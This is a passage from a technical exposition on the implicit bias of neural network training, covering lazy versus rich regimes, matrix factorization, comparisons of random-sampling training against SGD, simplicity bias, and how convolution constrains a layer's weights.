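Woodworth and colleagues also analyzed deeper networks, with wᵢ = uᵢᴰ − vᵢᴰ for depth D. The two limits are the same at every depth from two upwards, but a deeper network gets close to the sparse one sooner as the starting weights shrink. If uᴰ and vᴰ start at 0.01, w₁ ends at 0.10 in the two-layer network and at 0.04 in a three-layer one. In the previous section, by contrast, deeper diagonal networks had a different limit, the 2/D-norm. The architectures are essentially the same, so the difference comes from the loss.

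### Lazy and rich training

With a = 10, u₂ moves from 10 to about 10.02 during training. With a = 0.01, it grows from 0.01 to about 1. The first run is in the lazy regime and the second is in the rich regime.

The two cases differ in whether K changes during training. K is the table, from the first section, of how much a step correcting one prediction shifts another. In the example, the part of K that belongs to wᵢ is 4(uᵢ² + vᵢ²). It hardly changes when a = 10, but when a = 0.01 it grows about 50-fold for the first input and 5,000-fold for the second, so by the end of training the network responds mainly to the second input. In larger networks, the corresponding change is in the features that the hidden units compute.

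K at the starting weights, as a function of any two inputs, is called the neural tangent kernel, a term from a 2018 paper by Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler. If K stays at this value throughout training, the formula in the first section gives the trained network's prediction on every new input. In that case, the architecture and the starting weights determine, before training starts, how training on one input affects the prediction on another.

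Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, gave lazy training its name and a test for when it occurs. For the squared loss, training is lazy when the following number is much smaller than 1:

κ = ‖h − y‖ · ‖D²h‖ / ‖Dh‖²

Here h is the list of starting outputs, y the targets, and Dh and D²h the first and second derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. κ is small when the outputs can reach the targets before their derivatives change much. In the two-input example, κ = 1/(5a²). This gives 2,000 for a = 0.01, 20 for a = 0.1 and 0.2 for a = 1, which agrees with the table, where a = 1 is close to the large-start limit.

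The formula for κ gives three ways to make a network lazy. The most direct is to multiply its output by a constant α while keeping the starting output near zero, which lowers κ in proportion to 1/α. Larger starting weights have the same effect, because multiplying all the starting weights of a q-layer ReLU network without bias terms by λ multiplies its output by λ^q.

Width has a less direct effect. Suppose a network adds up the outputs of m hidden units with random starting weights. The starting outputs partly cancel, so their sum grows only like √m, but the units' contributions to K don't cancel, so K grows like m. In a very wide network, each unit's weights therefore need to move only slightly to change the output. Chizat and colleagues show that dividing the sum by √m makes the network lazy as m grows, while dividing it by m keeps it in the rich regime.

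Woodworth and colleagues make the same point with a product of two matrices whose shared dimension, the width, is k. If the entries of the two matrices start at random with typical size α, the entries of the product start at about α²√k, but the regime depends on α²k. With k = 10,000 and α² = 0.001, α²√k is 0.1 and α²k is 10, so the network is lazy even though its weights are small and it starts near the zero function. This dependence on width explains why the very wide networks that Lee and colleagues analyzed behave like linear models.

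### What lazy training does to real networks

Chizat and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network to imitate another with three hidden units. When the starting weights were small, the hidden units turned towards the target network's three directions. When the starting weights were large, the units barely moved, but the network still fitted the training data. In a version with 100 inputs and 1,000 examples, the error on new data rose with the size of the starting weights until it levelled off at the linearized model's error.

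Woodworth and colleagues trained a network with 5,000 hidden units on MNIST, varying the size of the starting weights. Every run reached 100% accuracy on the training set. The test error was about 1.4% when the starting weights were at most twice the usual size, and about 2.4% when they were at least 50 times the usual size. Training only the output layer and leaving the random hidden units unchanged gave a test error of 2.7%. The researchers chose the learning rate separately for each starting size, so a poorly chosen learning rate is unlikely to explain the gap.

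The gap looks much larger on CIFAR-10, but the comparison is less well controlled. Chizat and colleagues widened two standard convolutional networks and trained a normal version and a lazy version of each.

| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, usual training | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| VGG-11, lazy | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet, usual training | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| ResNet, lazy | 55.0% | 56.7% |

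The lazy networks failed to fit their training data. Some patterns of change across the predictions have very small eigenvalues in K, and lazy training would have taken far too long to learn them. These results are therefore weak evidence about which interpolating solution is better. Chizat and colleagues also cite a linearized convolutional network with a specially designed architecture that reached 77.4%, so architecture still matters in the lazy regime. Methods with fixed, hand-designed or random features reached 82% to 84%, better than any of the lazy networks.

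Common recipes for choosing starting weights seem to put networks near the boundary between the regimes. Woodworth and colleagues found that the standard scale gave good test error, and that somewhat larger starting weights put the network in the lazy regime. They suggest that the standard scale is a good compromise, since networks with smaller starting weights can generalize better but are harder to train.

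### Why the loss decides whether the start matters

We can change only the objective in the two-input example by labelling the input (1, 2) as a yes and using the exponential loss e^(−f), where f = w₁ + 2w₂. The formula wᵢ = 2a² sinh(s xᵢ) still holds, because the new loss changes only how fast s grows. With the squared loss, s stops growing when the error reaches zero, but with the exponential loss it grows without limit. The ratio w₁/w₂ equals 1/(2 cosh s), which starts at 1/2 and falls towards 0. Whatever the value of a, the weights begin in the direction (1, 2), the lazy solution, and turn towards (0, 1), the sparse one.

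However, training may be unable to get close to this limit. The f needed to reach a given direction is proportional to a². With a = 0.1, w₁ has fallen to about 5% of w₂ when the loss is 10⁻⁴. With a = 1, reaching the same direction requires an f one hundred times as large, which means a loss of 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, smaller than any positive number that double-precision arithmetic can store.

*Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues, 2020) proves that a diagonal network of depth D that starts at scale a and trains to a loss of ε leaves the lazy regime when log(1/ε) becomes comparable to aᴰ. Until then, the network follows the classifier with the largest Euclidean margin. Afterwards, a two-layer network passes through the minimizers of Q, from the large-a end to the small-a end, provided the set of examples with the smallest margins stays the same. Even in tiny simulated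 problems with moderate starting weights and ordinary training accuracy, the solutions matched neither limit.

The margin theorems in the previous section therefore hold for endless training but can be misleading about training that stops. A network that has fitted its data may stay close to the lazy solution for a long time before leaving it, which is one proposed explanation for the delayed generalization described in the section on modular addition.

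### Step size and random batches

The calculations so far assume infinitely small steps, which keep the product uᵢvᵢ at its starting value a² throughout training because uᵢ grows by the same factor by which vᵢ shrinks. Steps of finite size shrink this product, just as they shrink the difference u² − v² for w = uv in the previous section. Here a step of size η multiplies the product by 1 − 4η²gᵢ², where gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to wᵢ. After many steps, the network behaves as if it had started from smaller weights.

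*Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* proves that, for networks of any depth, gradient descent on the squared loss with steps below a stated limit reaches the same solution that infinitely small steps would reach from a different starting point. The shift in the starting point is at most proportional to the largest step size. Earlier results for networks with more than two layers needed exponentially small steps or had exponentially large errors.

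A smaller effective start doesn't always give a sparser solution, because the shrinking is uneven. In the two-input example, g₂ is twice g₁, so each step shrinks the product for the second input about four times as much. This holds back the second input, so w₁ ends slightly larger than it would with infinitely small steps. The theorem also extends to SGD, where the slopes come from random batches. The average of the squared batch slopes is larger than the square of the average slope, so the noise between batches shrinks the products further.

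### Filling in the missing entries of a matrix

In matrix completion, the table-filling task from the experiments of Kerekes and colleagues, a model sees some entries of a table and predicts the others. If each entry is a separate weight, gradient descent changes only the entries it has data for. If the table is instead a product of two matrices, W = W₂W₁, the entries share weights, so training also changes the missing ones. When the factors are square, the product can still be any square matrix, so the architecture doesn't rule out any way of filling in the table.

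Whether training recovers the missing entries depends on the structure of the table. The rank of a matrix is the number of linearly independent rows it has. In a matrix of rank 1, every row is a multiple of a single row, so if the first row is (1, 2) and the second is (3, ?), the missing entry must be 6. Gradient descent on W₂W₁ with small steps and small starting weights tends to find matrices of low rank and often recovers the missing entries.

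*Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017), by Gunasekar and colleagues, proposed an explanation. They found that gradient descent reached solutions with a low nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values, even with too few observations to determine the matrix. They conjectured that with full-sized factors, as the steps and the starting weights shrink towards zero, training reaches the solution with the smallest nuclear norm. The nuclear norm plays the role that the sum of absolute weights plays in a diagonal network. They proved the conjecture for cases where the matrices describing the measurements commute, meaning that multiplying them in a different order gives the same result. The proof does not cover ordinary matrix completion, where these matrices do not commute.

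Matrix completion also has lazy and rich regimes. Woodworth and colleagues trained a product of two matrices on 60 of the 100 entries of a rank-1 matrix. When α²k was much smaller than 1, the solution had almost the smallest possible nuclear norm. When α²k was much larger than 1, the missing entries stayed at their random starting values. The result agrees with the conjecture but tests it only weakly, because with this many observations the matrix of lowest rank and the matrix of smallest nuclear norm are typically the same.

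In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019) used products of two, three or four matrices to complete 100 by 100 tables of rank 5 or 10. When many entries were available, every depth recovered the table and came close to the smallest nuclear norm. With few entries, products of three or four matrices had much lower error than products of two. In these cases, every depth found matrices with a larger nuclear norm than the solution that minimizes it, but a lower effective rank, a smoothed version of rank that counts very small singular values as almost absent.

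Their analysis of the training path explains why depth helps. In a product of N matrices, a singular value of size σ changes at a rate proportional to σ^(2 − 2/N). For a single matrix the exponent is 0, so the rate doesn't depend on σ. Other things being equal, a singular value of 0.1 changes 10 times as fast as one of 0.01 at depth two, about 22 times as fast at depth three and about 32 times as fast at depth four. As a result, a few singular values grow early and fit the data while the rest are still close to zero.

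Arora and colleagues also found that the proof for commuting measurements works at every depth and always gives the solution with the smallest nuclear norm. The best theoretical evidence for the conjecture therefore came from a special case in which depth does not affect the limit, although their experiments had shown that it usually does.

### Two matrices that contradict the norm account

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, found a case that excludes the nuclear norm and every other norm. A 2-by-2 matrix has three known entries:

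| | |
|---|---|
| ? | 1 |
| 1 | 0 |

If the missing entry is z, any matrix that fits has determinant z·0 − 1·1 = −1, so its two singular values multiply to 1 and its nuclear norm is √(z² + 4). The norm is smallest at z = 0, where both singular values are 1. As z grows, one singular value grows and the other shrinks towards zero. At z = 100 they are about 100 and 0.01. No solution has rank 1, but a large enough z brings the matrix as close to rank 1 as we like. Minimizing any norm therefore keeps z bounded, while lowering the effective rank sends z to infinity.

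Razin and Cohen prove that when a product of two or more matrices is fitted to the three known entries by gradient descent with infinitely small steps, z goes towards infinity with a probability of at least one half over the random start. The growth rule for singular values helps explain this. At depth two or more, a singular value near zero changes so slowly that it never reaches zero in a finite time, so the determinant keeps the sign it started with. If that sign is positive, the product of z and the bottom-right entry must exceed about 1 whenever the known entries are close to 1, 1 and 0. When the bottom-right entry is 0.01, for example, z must be above about 100.

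This matrix may be a special case, because no matrix that fits its known entries has the lowest rank. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (2020) gives an example where one does. Six entries of a symmetric 4-by-4 matrix are known, each either 1 or 100. A rank-1 matrix with a nuclear norm of 20,002 fits them, and so does a rank-2 matrix with a nuclear norm of 400. With infinitely small steps and vanishingly small starting weights, training reaches the rank-1 matrix, which disproves the original conjecture. The two solutions differ in every missing entry. In the second row and fourth column, for example, the rank-1 matrix has 10,000 and the rank-2 matrix has 1.

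Both examples were constructed to separate rank from norm, and neither shows how often real data do so. Together with the experiments on larger tables, they support low rank as the better description. Razin and Cohen also report that gradient descent tends to find low-rank solutions in tensor factorization, which extends matrix factorization to arrays with more than two dimensions and corresponds to a certain nonlinear network. None of these results shows that gradient descent is necessary for the preference for low rank, but randomly sampling the weights can test whether it is.

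### Can the preference always be written as a penalty?

For the two-layer diagonal network, adding Q to the objective with a very small coefficient would select the same solution that training finds without it, although Q depends on the starting weights as well as on the architecture. For products of matrices, the counterexamples rule out norms, but a penalty similar to rank might still work. Asking whether a penalty can reproduce the result of training only makes sense for penalties that we can write down before training, because any single outcome minimizes some function, such as the distance to that outcome.

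As Razin and Cohen point out, a penalty can only describe gradient descent on a particular class of models, not the optimizer alone.

Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, try to measure the penalty in networks too complicated to solve by hand. They choose a family of candidate penalties and assume that the final weights minimize the loss plus one of them. At such a minimum, the slopes of the loss and the penalty cancel. Suppose the loss is (θ − 3)²/2 and training stops at θ = 2. The slope of the loss there is −1, and a penalty of λθ²/2 has slope 2λ, so λ must be 0.5. In a real network, each weight gives one such equation, and the method finds the penalty coefficients that best fit all the equations. A second version compares each update during training with the update that the loss alone would produce.

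The method recovered penalties that the researchers had added to the objective, on the absolute values and on the squares of the weights. It also recovered the squared penalty that theory predicts for early stopping (ending training before the loss has settled). The researchers then applied the method to dropout, which switches off random units during training. In deep nonlinear networks, the estimated strength of dropout as a penalty on squared weights varied with the dropout rate and the architecture.

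These estimates depend on the choice of candidate penalties. If two penalties have nearly parallel slopes, the data are not enough to tell them apart. A good match also does not guarantee that training with the penalty would produce the same network. Rudoler and colleagues therefore also propose removing dropout, adding the estimated penalty to the objective, and checking whether retraining leads to the same weights.

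The method also cannot detect the preferences described in this section. If θ stops at 3 in the example above, the slope of the loss is zero, so the estimate of λ is zero. In the two-input network, the final slope is zero for every value of a, and with very small steps every update follows the slope of the loss exactly, yet the solutions still range from (0, 1) to (0.4, 0.8). The method can measure what dropout, early stopping or random batches add to plain gradient descent, but its estimate of regularization would be zero for plain gradient descent from a small start.

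## Networks drawn at random that happen to fit the data

To find out how much of a solution comes from the optimizer, we can replace the optimizer with random sampling. Guess-and-check draws all the weights at random, tests the network on the training set, and repeats until a network gets every example right. It accepts the first network that fits, whichever that is, so if its networks do well on new data, the reason must lie in the architecture, the data and the distribution of the random weights.

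The volume of a set of weights is the probability that a random draw from that distribution lands in it. Guess-and-check returns each function with a probability equal to its share of the volume that fits the data. The volume hypothesis is the claim that solutions that generalize well fill most of that volume, so networks generalize regardless of the optimizer.

### Why functions that need few weights fill more of weight space

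A network with two inputs and four hidden ReLU units has 12 weights if each unit has two incoming weights and one outgoing weight. The network's output is the sum of the units' activations, each multiplied by its outgoing weight. If each weight can be −1, 0 or 1, there are 3¹² = 531,441 possible settings.

The function relu(x₁), which is 0 for negative x₁, needs only one unit, and computing it fixes that unit's three weights. The other three units must contribute nothing, which setting their outgoing weights to 0 ensures. Their six incoming weights can then take any value, which gives 3⁶ = 729 settings. Any of the four units can be the one that computes the function, so at least 4 × 729 = 2,916 settings compute relu(x₁).

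The function relu(x₁) + relu(x₂) + relu(x₁ + x₂) + relu(x₁ − x₂) needs all four units. Only the order of the units can vary, and each order determines all 12 weights, so exactly 24 weight settings compute the function. Both this function and relu(x₁) fit the training example, which has input (−2, −1) and output 0. Given that example, guess-and-check is more than 120 times as likely to return relu(x₁) as the longer function. If we counted functions instead of weight settings, each would count once. This difference matters for the counting arguments in the dispute over scheming AI systems.

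Adding a fifth hidden unit multiplies the number of settings by 27. A network that computes relu(x₁) still does so if the new unit's outgoing weight is 0, so the share of settings counted above falls by less than a factor of three. A function that needs few units therefore keeps much of its share as the network grows.

When weights can take any real value, an exact setting has zero volume, and the volume of a solution set depends mainly on how many dimensions are free. Suppose each weight lies between −1 and 1, and each weight that a function needs must stay within an interval of length 0.01. A solution that restricts 6 of the 12 weights then has 200⁶, or about 6 × 10¹³, times the volume of one that restricts all 12. As the tolerance shrinks, the sets with the most free dimensions take up nearly all of the total solution volume.

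### Early evidence from random networks

Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis argued that this kind of bias exists in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2019). They found that networks with random weights compute simple functions, meaning those with compressible outputs, far more often than complex ones.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021) extended the argument to training in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost*. A function's prior probability is the probability that random weights compute it. Discarding every function that contradicts the training data and rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to 1 gives the posterior. Guess-and-check samples from this posterior exactly. Mingard and colleagues argued that SGD reaches functions with roughly the same probabilities, which would mean that most of the inductive bias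 does not come from the optimizer.

Mingard and colleagues estimate the posterior by treating a network as a Gaussian process, a kind of random function that matches networks exactly only at infinite width. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that the estimate therefore does not apply to practical networks. Mingard and colleagues returned to the subject in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025). *Deep lifts* cites that paper and their earlier one as evidence that the architecture's prior over functions captures a significant part of the bias seen under SGD.

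In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2020) varied the optimizer, training the same convolutional network with 11 gradient methods and 2 non-gradient methods. Every method produced networks that generalized far better than a linear model, and the researchers attributed this largely to the geometry of the loss. However, all 13 methods improve a starting network step by step, so they could share a bias that guess-and-check lacks.

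### Guess-and-check against SGD

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, compared SGD with guess-and-check and with Pattern Search, which improves the weights without computing gradients. On very small training sets, both methods reached test accuracy comparable to that of SGD.

Chiang and colleagues also trained networks with a "poisoned" loss, which rewarded them for fitting 11 training examples while failing on five test examples. SGD found such networks, so solutions that fit the training data but generalize badly exist, and changing the objective can lead SGD to them. With the ordinary loss, SGD did not find them. Chiang and colleagues concluded that generalization comes mainly from the architecture and that the bias of SGD is secondary.

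Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison and traced part of this result to the starting weights. They fitted 2,000 LeNets, which are small convolutional networks, to 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7. When they drew each starting weight uniformly between −1 and 1, as in the earlier study, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on test images and guess-and-check averaged 82.8%. With standard starting weights, which are smaller in wider layers, SGD reached 96.3%.

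Guess-and-check did not improve, because the scale of the weights has no effect on it. In these ReLU networks, multiplying a whole layer by 10 multiplies the outputs by 10 and leaves the predicted class unchanged. SGD is sensitive to scale because large weights produce large outputs, which bring the logistic loss and its slope close to zero as soon as every training example is classified correctly. Training then almost stops while the decision boundary is still close to some of the training images. The earlier study had in effect compared guess-and-check with SGD that stopped too soon.

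Random guessing would score about 50% on this task. Random networks that fit the 16 images score about 33 points more, without an optimizer. Properly initialized SGD adds another 13 or 14 points, which cuts the error from about 17% to about 4%. The architecture therefore has a useful bias, but the claim that the optimizer hardly matters is false even in this small experiment.

Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found. These networks already fitted all the training images, but further training improved their test accuracy in almost every case, to about the level that SGD reaches from its usual initialization. The solutions that SGD tends to find must therefore take up only a small part of the volume that fits the data.

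The objective contributes to this difference. Guess-and-check accepts any network that gets the labels right, whereas SGD continues to lower the logistic loss afterwards, which favours a larger margin. Chiang and colleagues tried to control for this by comparing networks with similar losses, after adjusting for the size of the weights. With good starting weights, however, the two methods reach such different losses that almost no networks can be matched this way. When Peleg and Hein stopped SGD after a single epoch, its networks had losses similar to those from guess-and-check, and they still did better on test images at the same loss. So a lower final loss does not explain all of SGD's advantage.

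### What width and depth change

Peleg and Hein then varied the size of the networks. They attribute the effect of a change in size to the architecture if it is the same for guess-and-check and SGD, and to the optimizer if it appears only with SGD. They used LeNets, fully connected networks and small residual networks on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Wider networks did better with SGD in every case. With guess-and-check, accuracy stayed about the same, except for a slight rise in the narrowest LeNets on CIFAR-10. The probability that a random network fits the training data did not change with width. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD, which found solutions with larger margins in wider networks. Because the architecture is what changed, the result is better described as an interaction between width and SGD, in which width gives SGD better solutions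 to reach without making those solutions more common.

Chiang and colleagues reported that width also helps guess-and-check. They compared networks after dividing the outputs by the product of the norms of the weight matrices. That product is only loosely related to how steeply the output changes with the input, and the mismatch can grow with width. When Peleg and Hein divided by an estimate of the steepness instead, the trend with width at a given loss reversed. They base their conclusion on average test accuracy, which needs no such adjustment.

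Adding layers always made guess-and-check worse, while SGD got worse or stayed the same, depending on the architecture and the data. In LeNets, SGD offset the harm from added layers on an easy pair of classes such as 0 and 7, but did worse on harder pairs. Random deep networks also fitted the training data less often than shallow ones. Peleg and Hein attribute the harm to the architecture, but they do not claim that depth is harmful in general, since deep networks do well when data are plentiful.

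All of these training sets are tiny, because the number of draws that guess-and-check needs grows exponentially with the number of examples. A network that assigned two labels at random would fit 16 examples once in 65,536 draws and 32 examples once in 4.3 billion. Peleg and Hein stopped at 32 images for MNIST and 24 for CIFAR-10. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* argues that the balance may shift towards the architecture with more data.

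### From a count to a guarantee

Proofs can cover training sets that are too large for guess-and-check. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, turned the count of unused units into a bound on the error. They assume that a narrow network, called the teacher, gives the correct label for every input. The randomly drawn network, called the student, has the same depth but wider layers. Let p be the probability that a random student computes the same function as the teacher. The argument has three steps:

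1. A student that matches the teacher always fits the training data, so guess-and-check needs at most about 1/p draws on average.
2. A network with an error rate above ε fits n independent examples with a probability below e^(−εn).
3. Among 1/p draws, the expected number of bad networks that fit by luck is therefore below e^(−εn)/p. This becomes small once n is well above log(1/p)/ε.

The full result is that the error stays below ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ if

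n > (log(1/p) + 3 log(2/δ))/ε

Getting an error below 10% with 95% probability requires 180 examples when p is one in a thousand and 249 when p is one in a million. The number of examples depends only on the logarithm of p, so the matching function can be very rare in weight space without requiring many more examples. The same argument shows that the bad networks' share of the fitting volume shrinks exponentially as examples are added.

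The value of p depends on the architecture. Buzaglo and colleagues let each weight take one of Q values, including zero. Suppose the student has 100 units in each layer and the teacher has 10. Between two layers, the student then has 10,000 weights and the teacher has 100. To copy the teacher, an ordinary fully connected student must fix about 1,000 weights, those leading into the ten working units. Of these, the weights from the 90 unused units must be zero.

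If the design also gives each unit a scaling weight, as some normalization methods do, a student can switch off an unused unit by setting that weight and the unit's added constant to zero. This reduces the number of values to fix to about 300. The bound on log(1/p) is the total number of fixed values times log Q, so this small change to the architecture reduces the number of examples needed for the guarantee. In convolutional networks, the number of channels (filters in a layer) replaces the number of units.

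Buzaglo and colleagues also calculated how small a teacher would have to be for their bound to match the test error of standard image networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. For ResNet18, which has a test error of 30%, the teacher would need one-eighth as many channels and about 241,000 weights. For ResNet50, which has a test error of 25%, it would need one-twentieth as many channels and about 159,000 weights. These sizes suggest that the bound is not absurd at this scale, but they do not explain why the networks generalize. Nobody knows whether such teachers exist, and Buzaglo and colleagues note that standard training might fail to find one even if it exists.

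### Real-valued weights and wrong labels

The count relies on weights that can be exactly zero. Buzaglo and colleagues have a version for real-valued weights, but it covers only two-layer networks and needs an added assumption about margins. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, October 2026) extends the argument to ReLU networks of any depth, with weights drawn uniformly from an interval.

Suppose a small network of width w and depth d reproduces the true function to within half of a chosen tolerance. Draw a network of width W and depth D uniformly from all those that fit n training examples to within the full tolerance. With high probability, the fraction of new inputs on which this network misses the true value by more than the tolerance is at most of order

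wdWD/n

up to logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on the number of inputs and outputs.

The proof constructs a large set of big networks that all behave like the small one. In each, some units copy the small network, and their weights can vary slightly around the original values. The remaining units have a strongly negative bias and receive only weak signals from the copying units, so their ReLUs output zero. The weights leading out of them can therefore take any value, which gives the set its large volume. The bound includes the extra factor d because small changes to the weights can add up from layer to layer, so a deeper small network may tolerate less variation. If the small network is unusually stable, the factor can be much smaller.

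The result also allows for wrong labels. If m of the n training labels are wrong by a bounded amount, the bound gains a term of order Wmd/n, even though the sampled network must reproduce the wrong labels. To prove this, Madhow and Wang add narrow spikes to the small network. These spikes fit the wrong labels and leave the network's output unchanged on almost all other inputs. When a fixed fraction of the labels is wrong, the added term does not vanish as n grows.

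These bounds still grow with the size of the large network. With W = 1,000, D = 20, w = 10 and d = 5, the product wdWD is one million, so even ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound guarantees nothing without more than a million training examples. That is fewer than the large network's roughly 20 million weights, but far more than the small network's roughly 500. Doubling W also doubles the bound, while Peleg and Hein found that SGD improves with width. The theorems describe an optimizer that nobody can run at scale, and they do not account for any effect of SGD itself.

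### Cases where gradient descent is needed

Whether the preference for low rank in matrix completion requires gradient descent depends on the shape of the network, according to *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025). The paper studies products of random matrices that have to match a set of measurements of an unknown low-rank matrix.

As the width grows at fixed depth, guess-and-check becomes no better than drawing one network and ignoring the data. Each entry in a product of two random matrices is a sum of many random terms, and as the number of terms grows, the entries approach independent normal random numbers. Keeping only tables whose known entries are right therefore does not make the missing entries more accurate. The theorem covers linear networks and networks whose activation function (the nonlinear step inside a unit)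 is antisymmetric, such as tanh. For normally distributed weights, the advantage over chance shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width.

Gradient descent started from small weights recovers the matrix in some of these cases. An earlier theorem guarantees this for linear networks of depth two when the measurements roughly preserve the size of every low-rank matrix. Alexander and colleagues believe theirs is the first formal proof that guess-and-check can do worse than gradient descent.

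Depth has the opposite effect. When we multiply many random matrices, the strongest direction outgrows the others. If each factor doubled its strength relative to the second strongest, ten factors would multiply its relative strength by 1,024. The product is therefore close to rank 1 even before we fit it to data. If the unknown matrix has rank 1, guess-and-check can recover it to within a fixed multiple of the training tolerance, and the probability of failure falls in proportion to one over the depth. The proof requires a linear network, suitable measurements and a rescaling that keeps the overall size of the product constant.

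In experiments with 5-by-5 matrices of rank 1 and 15 measurements, guess-and-check did worse as networks got wider and better as they got deeper. Gradient descent did well throughout with linear and tanh networks, but less well with leaky ReLU, a variant of ReLU that shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. The width theorem assumes a fixed threshold for how closely the network must fit the data, so it does not rule out that a stricter fit would help guess-and-check at every width.

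These results are consistent with the earlier bounds, which also become useless as the width grows if the number of examples is fixed. The experiments are harder to reconcile, since width left guess-and-check unchanged on images but made it fail here. One likely reason is that the columns of a matrix correspond to network inputs with nothing in common, while two images of a 7 share many bright pixels. A wide random network tends to give similar outputs for similar images, so a network that fits one 7 is more likely to fit the other.

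Depth helped in the matrix experiments but hurt in the image experiments. Alexander and colleagues suspect that other factors influenced the image results. It also matters that their target matrix has rank 1, because a deep product of random matrices tends towards rank 1.

### Choosing the preferred complexity

If random networks generalize because they favour simple functions, an architecture without that preference should not generalize. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) tested this by computing the outputs of untrained networks with random weights on a grid of inputs. They measured complexity by the frequencies in the output pattern, the order of the polynomials needed to describe it, and how well it compresses. The three measures largely agreed.

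| Lower complexity | No effect | Higher complexity |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and similar activation functions | Width | Other activation functions, such as tanh and sine |
| Small weights | Size of the added constants | Large weights |
| Layer normalization | | Depth |
| Residual connections | | Multiplying internal signals together |

The effect of depth and weight scale on the complexity of a random network's function depends on its activation function. Teney and colleagues found that random ReLU networks computed simple functions at every depth and weight scale they tried. With tanh, Gaussian or sine units, complexity rose steeply with both depth and weight scale. Layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a layer to a standard mean and spread, removed the effect of weight scale for all of these units.

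Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies by making each weight control one wave in a sum of waves. With random weights, its output looked like white noise, and training it with gradient descent gave practically useless results. They report that the findings of Chiang and colleagues still hold when the loss is changed from cross-entropy to squared error, but not when this architecture is used. The success of guess-and-check therefore depends on how the architecture maps weights to functions.

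The same choices affect transformers, the type of network behind current language models. An untrained GPT-2 tends to generate compressible sequences, in line with what Goldblum and colleagues had found. Replacing its usual activation function with ReLU made the sequences simpler, and replacing it with tanh or sine made them more complex.

Teney and colleagues then trained networks on tasks where simple functions are the wrong answer. The networks had to classify lists of integers by a rule that repeats as the sum of the integers grows, and three versions of the task differed in how fast the rule repeated. ReLU networks could fit the training data perfectly, but they generalized only on the slowest version. Some networks with other activation functions learned all three versions when the researchers multiplied the input to each unit by a suitable constant. The best constant was larger when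 the rule repeated faster. Some activation functions failed at every setting, so the right level of complexity is not enough.

Teney and colleagues tested whether gradient descent merely stays close to the complexity of its starting point. They trained a network with a bias towards simplicity, starting from weights that computed a complex function. Training did not lead to a complex solution, which suggests that the architecture matters more here than the starting function.

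In another experiment, each handwritten digit had a band of colour beside it. In the training data, both the colour and the digit predicted the target value, so a network could fit the data using either. With tanh, Gaussian and sine units, a small constant led the trained network to rely on the colour, the simpler feature. Accuracy based on the digit was highest at an intermediate constant and fell at larger ones, most quickly for sine units, whose complexity also rises fastest.

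## Image recognition: convolution, and how far data replaces it

The preference for simple functions described in the previous section could help with many kinds of data, whereas convolution is a bias designed for images. The convolutional network in the first section scored far higher on CIFAR-10 test images than the fully connected one, although both fitted the training images equally well. A large enough fully connected network can compute everything a convolutional one can, but training it rarely finds a solution that does as well on test images.

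### Two constraints on a table of weights

Take an image with three pixels in its top row (x₁ to x₃) and three in its bottom row (x₄ to x₆), and a layer with two outputs. A fully connected layer has 12 weights, one for each pair of pixel and output. A convolutional layer slides a 2-by-2 filter with weights f₁ to f₄ across the image. Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023), in *Scaling MLPs*, write it as a special case of the fully connected layer:

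| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ | x₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First output | f₁ | f₂ | 0 | f₃ | f₄ | 0 |
| Second output | 0 | f₁ | f₂ | 0 | f₃ | f₄ |

With local connections, each output depends only on a 2-by-2 patch, so four of the 12 weights are zero. Weight sharing leaves only four different values among the other eight. As a result, when a pattern moves across the image, the layer's response moves with it.

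A fully connected layer computes the same function if its weights match this table, but the loss does not favour such weights over others that fit the training data. D'Ascoli and colleagues (2019) placed convolutional networks inside larger fully connected ones. According to Neyshabur's *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch* (2020), they found that SGD has difficulty reaching the regions of weight space that express convolutions.

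### Why gradient descent ignores the layout of the pixels

Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, use a symmetry to explain the problem. They treat an image as a list x of numbers and multiply it by a rotation matrix R, which preserves the lengths of such lists and the angles between them. Unlike turning the picture on its side, this generally mixes every pixel with every other, so neighbouring pixels lose their relation to each other.

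Let W be the weights of a fully connected network's first layer, which computes Wx.

1. Replace every image x by Rx and the starting weights W by WRᵀ. Because RᵀR is the identity matrix, WRᵀRx = Wx. The later layers receive the same signals as before, and the loss is the same.
2. The slope of the loss with respect to W is a sum of terms gxᵀ, where g is the slope with respect to the signal Wx. For the rotated images each term becomes gxᵀRᵀ. Each gradient step therefore changes the rotated run's weights by the original change times Rᵀ, and the two runs make matching predictions throughout.
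3. If the starting weights are independent Gaussian (normally distributed) numbers with the same spread, W and WRᵀ are equally likely. Training on rotated images therefore produces the same predictions with the same probabilities.

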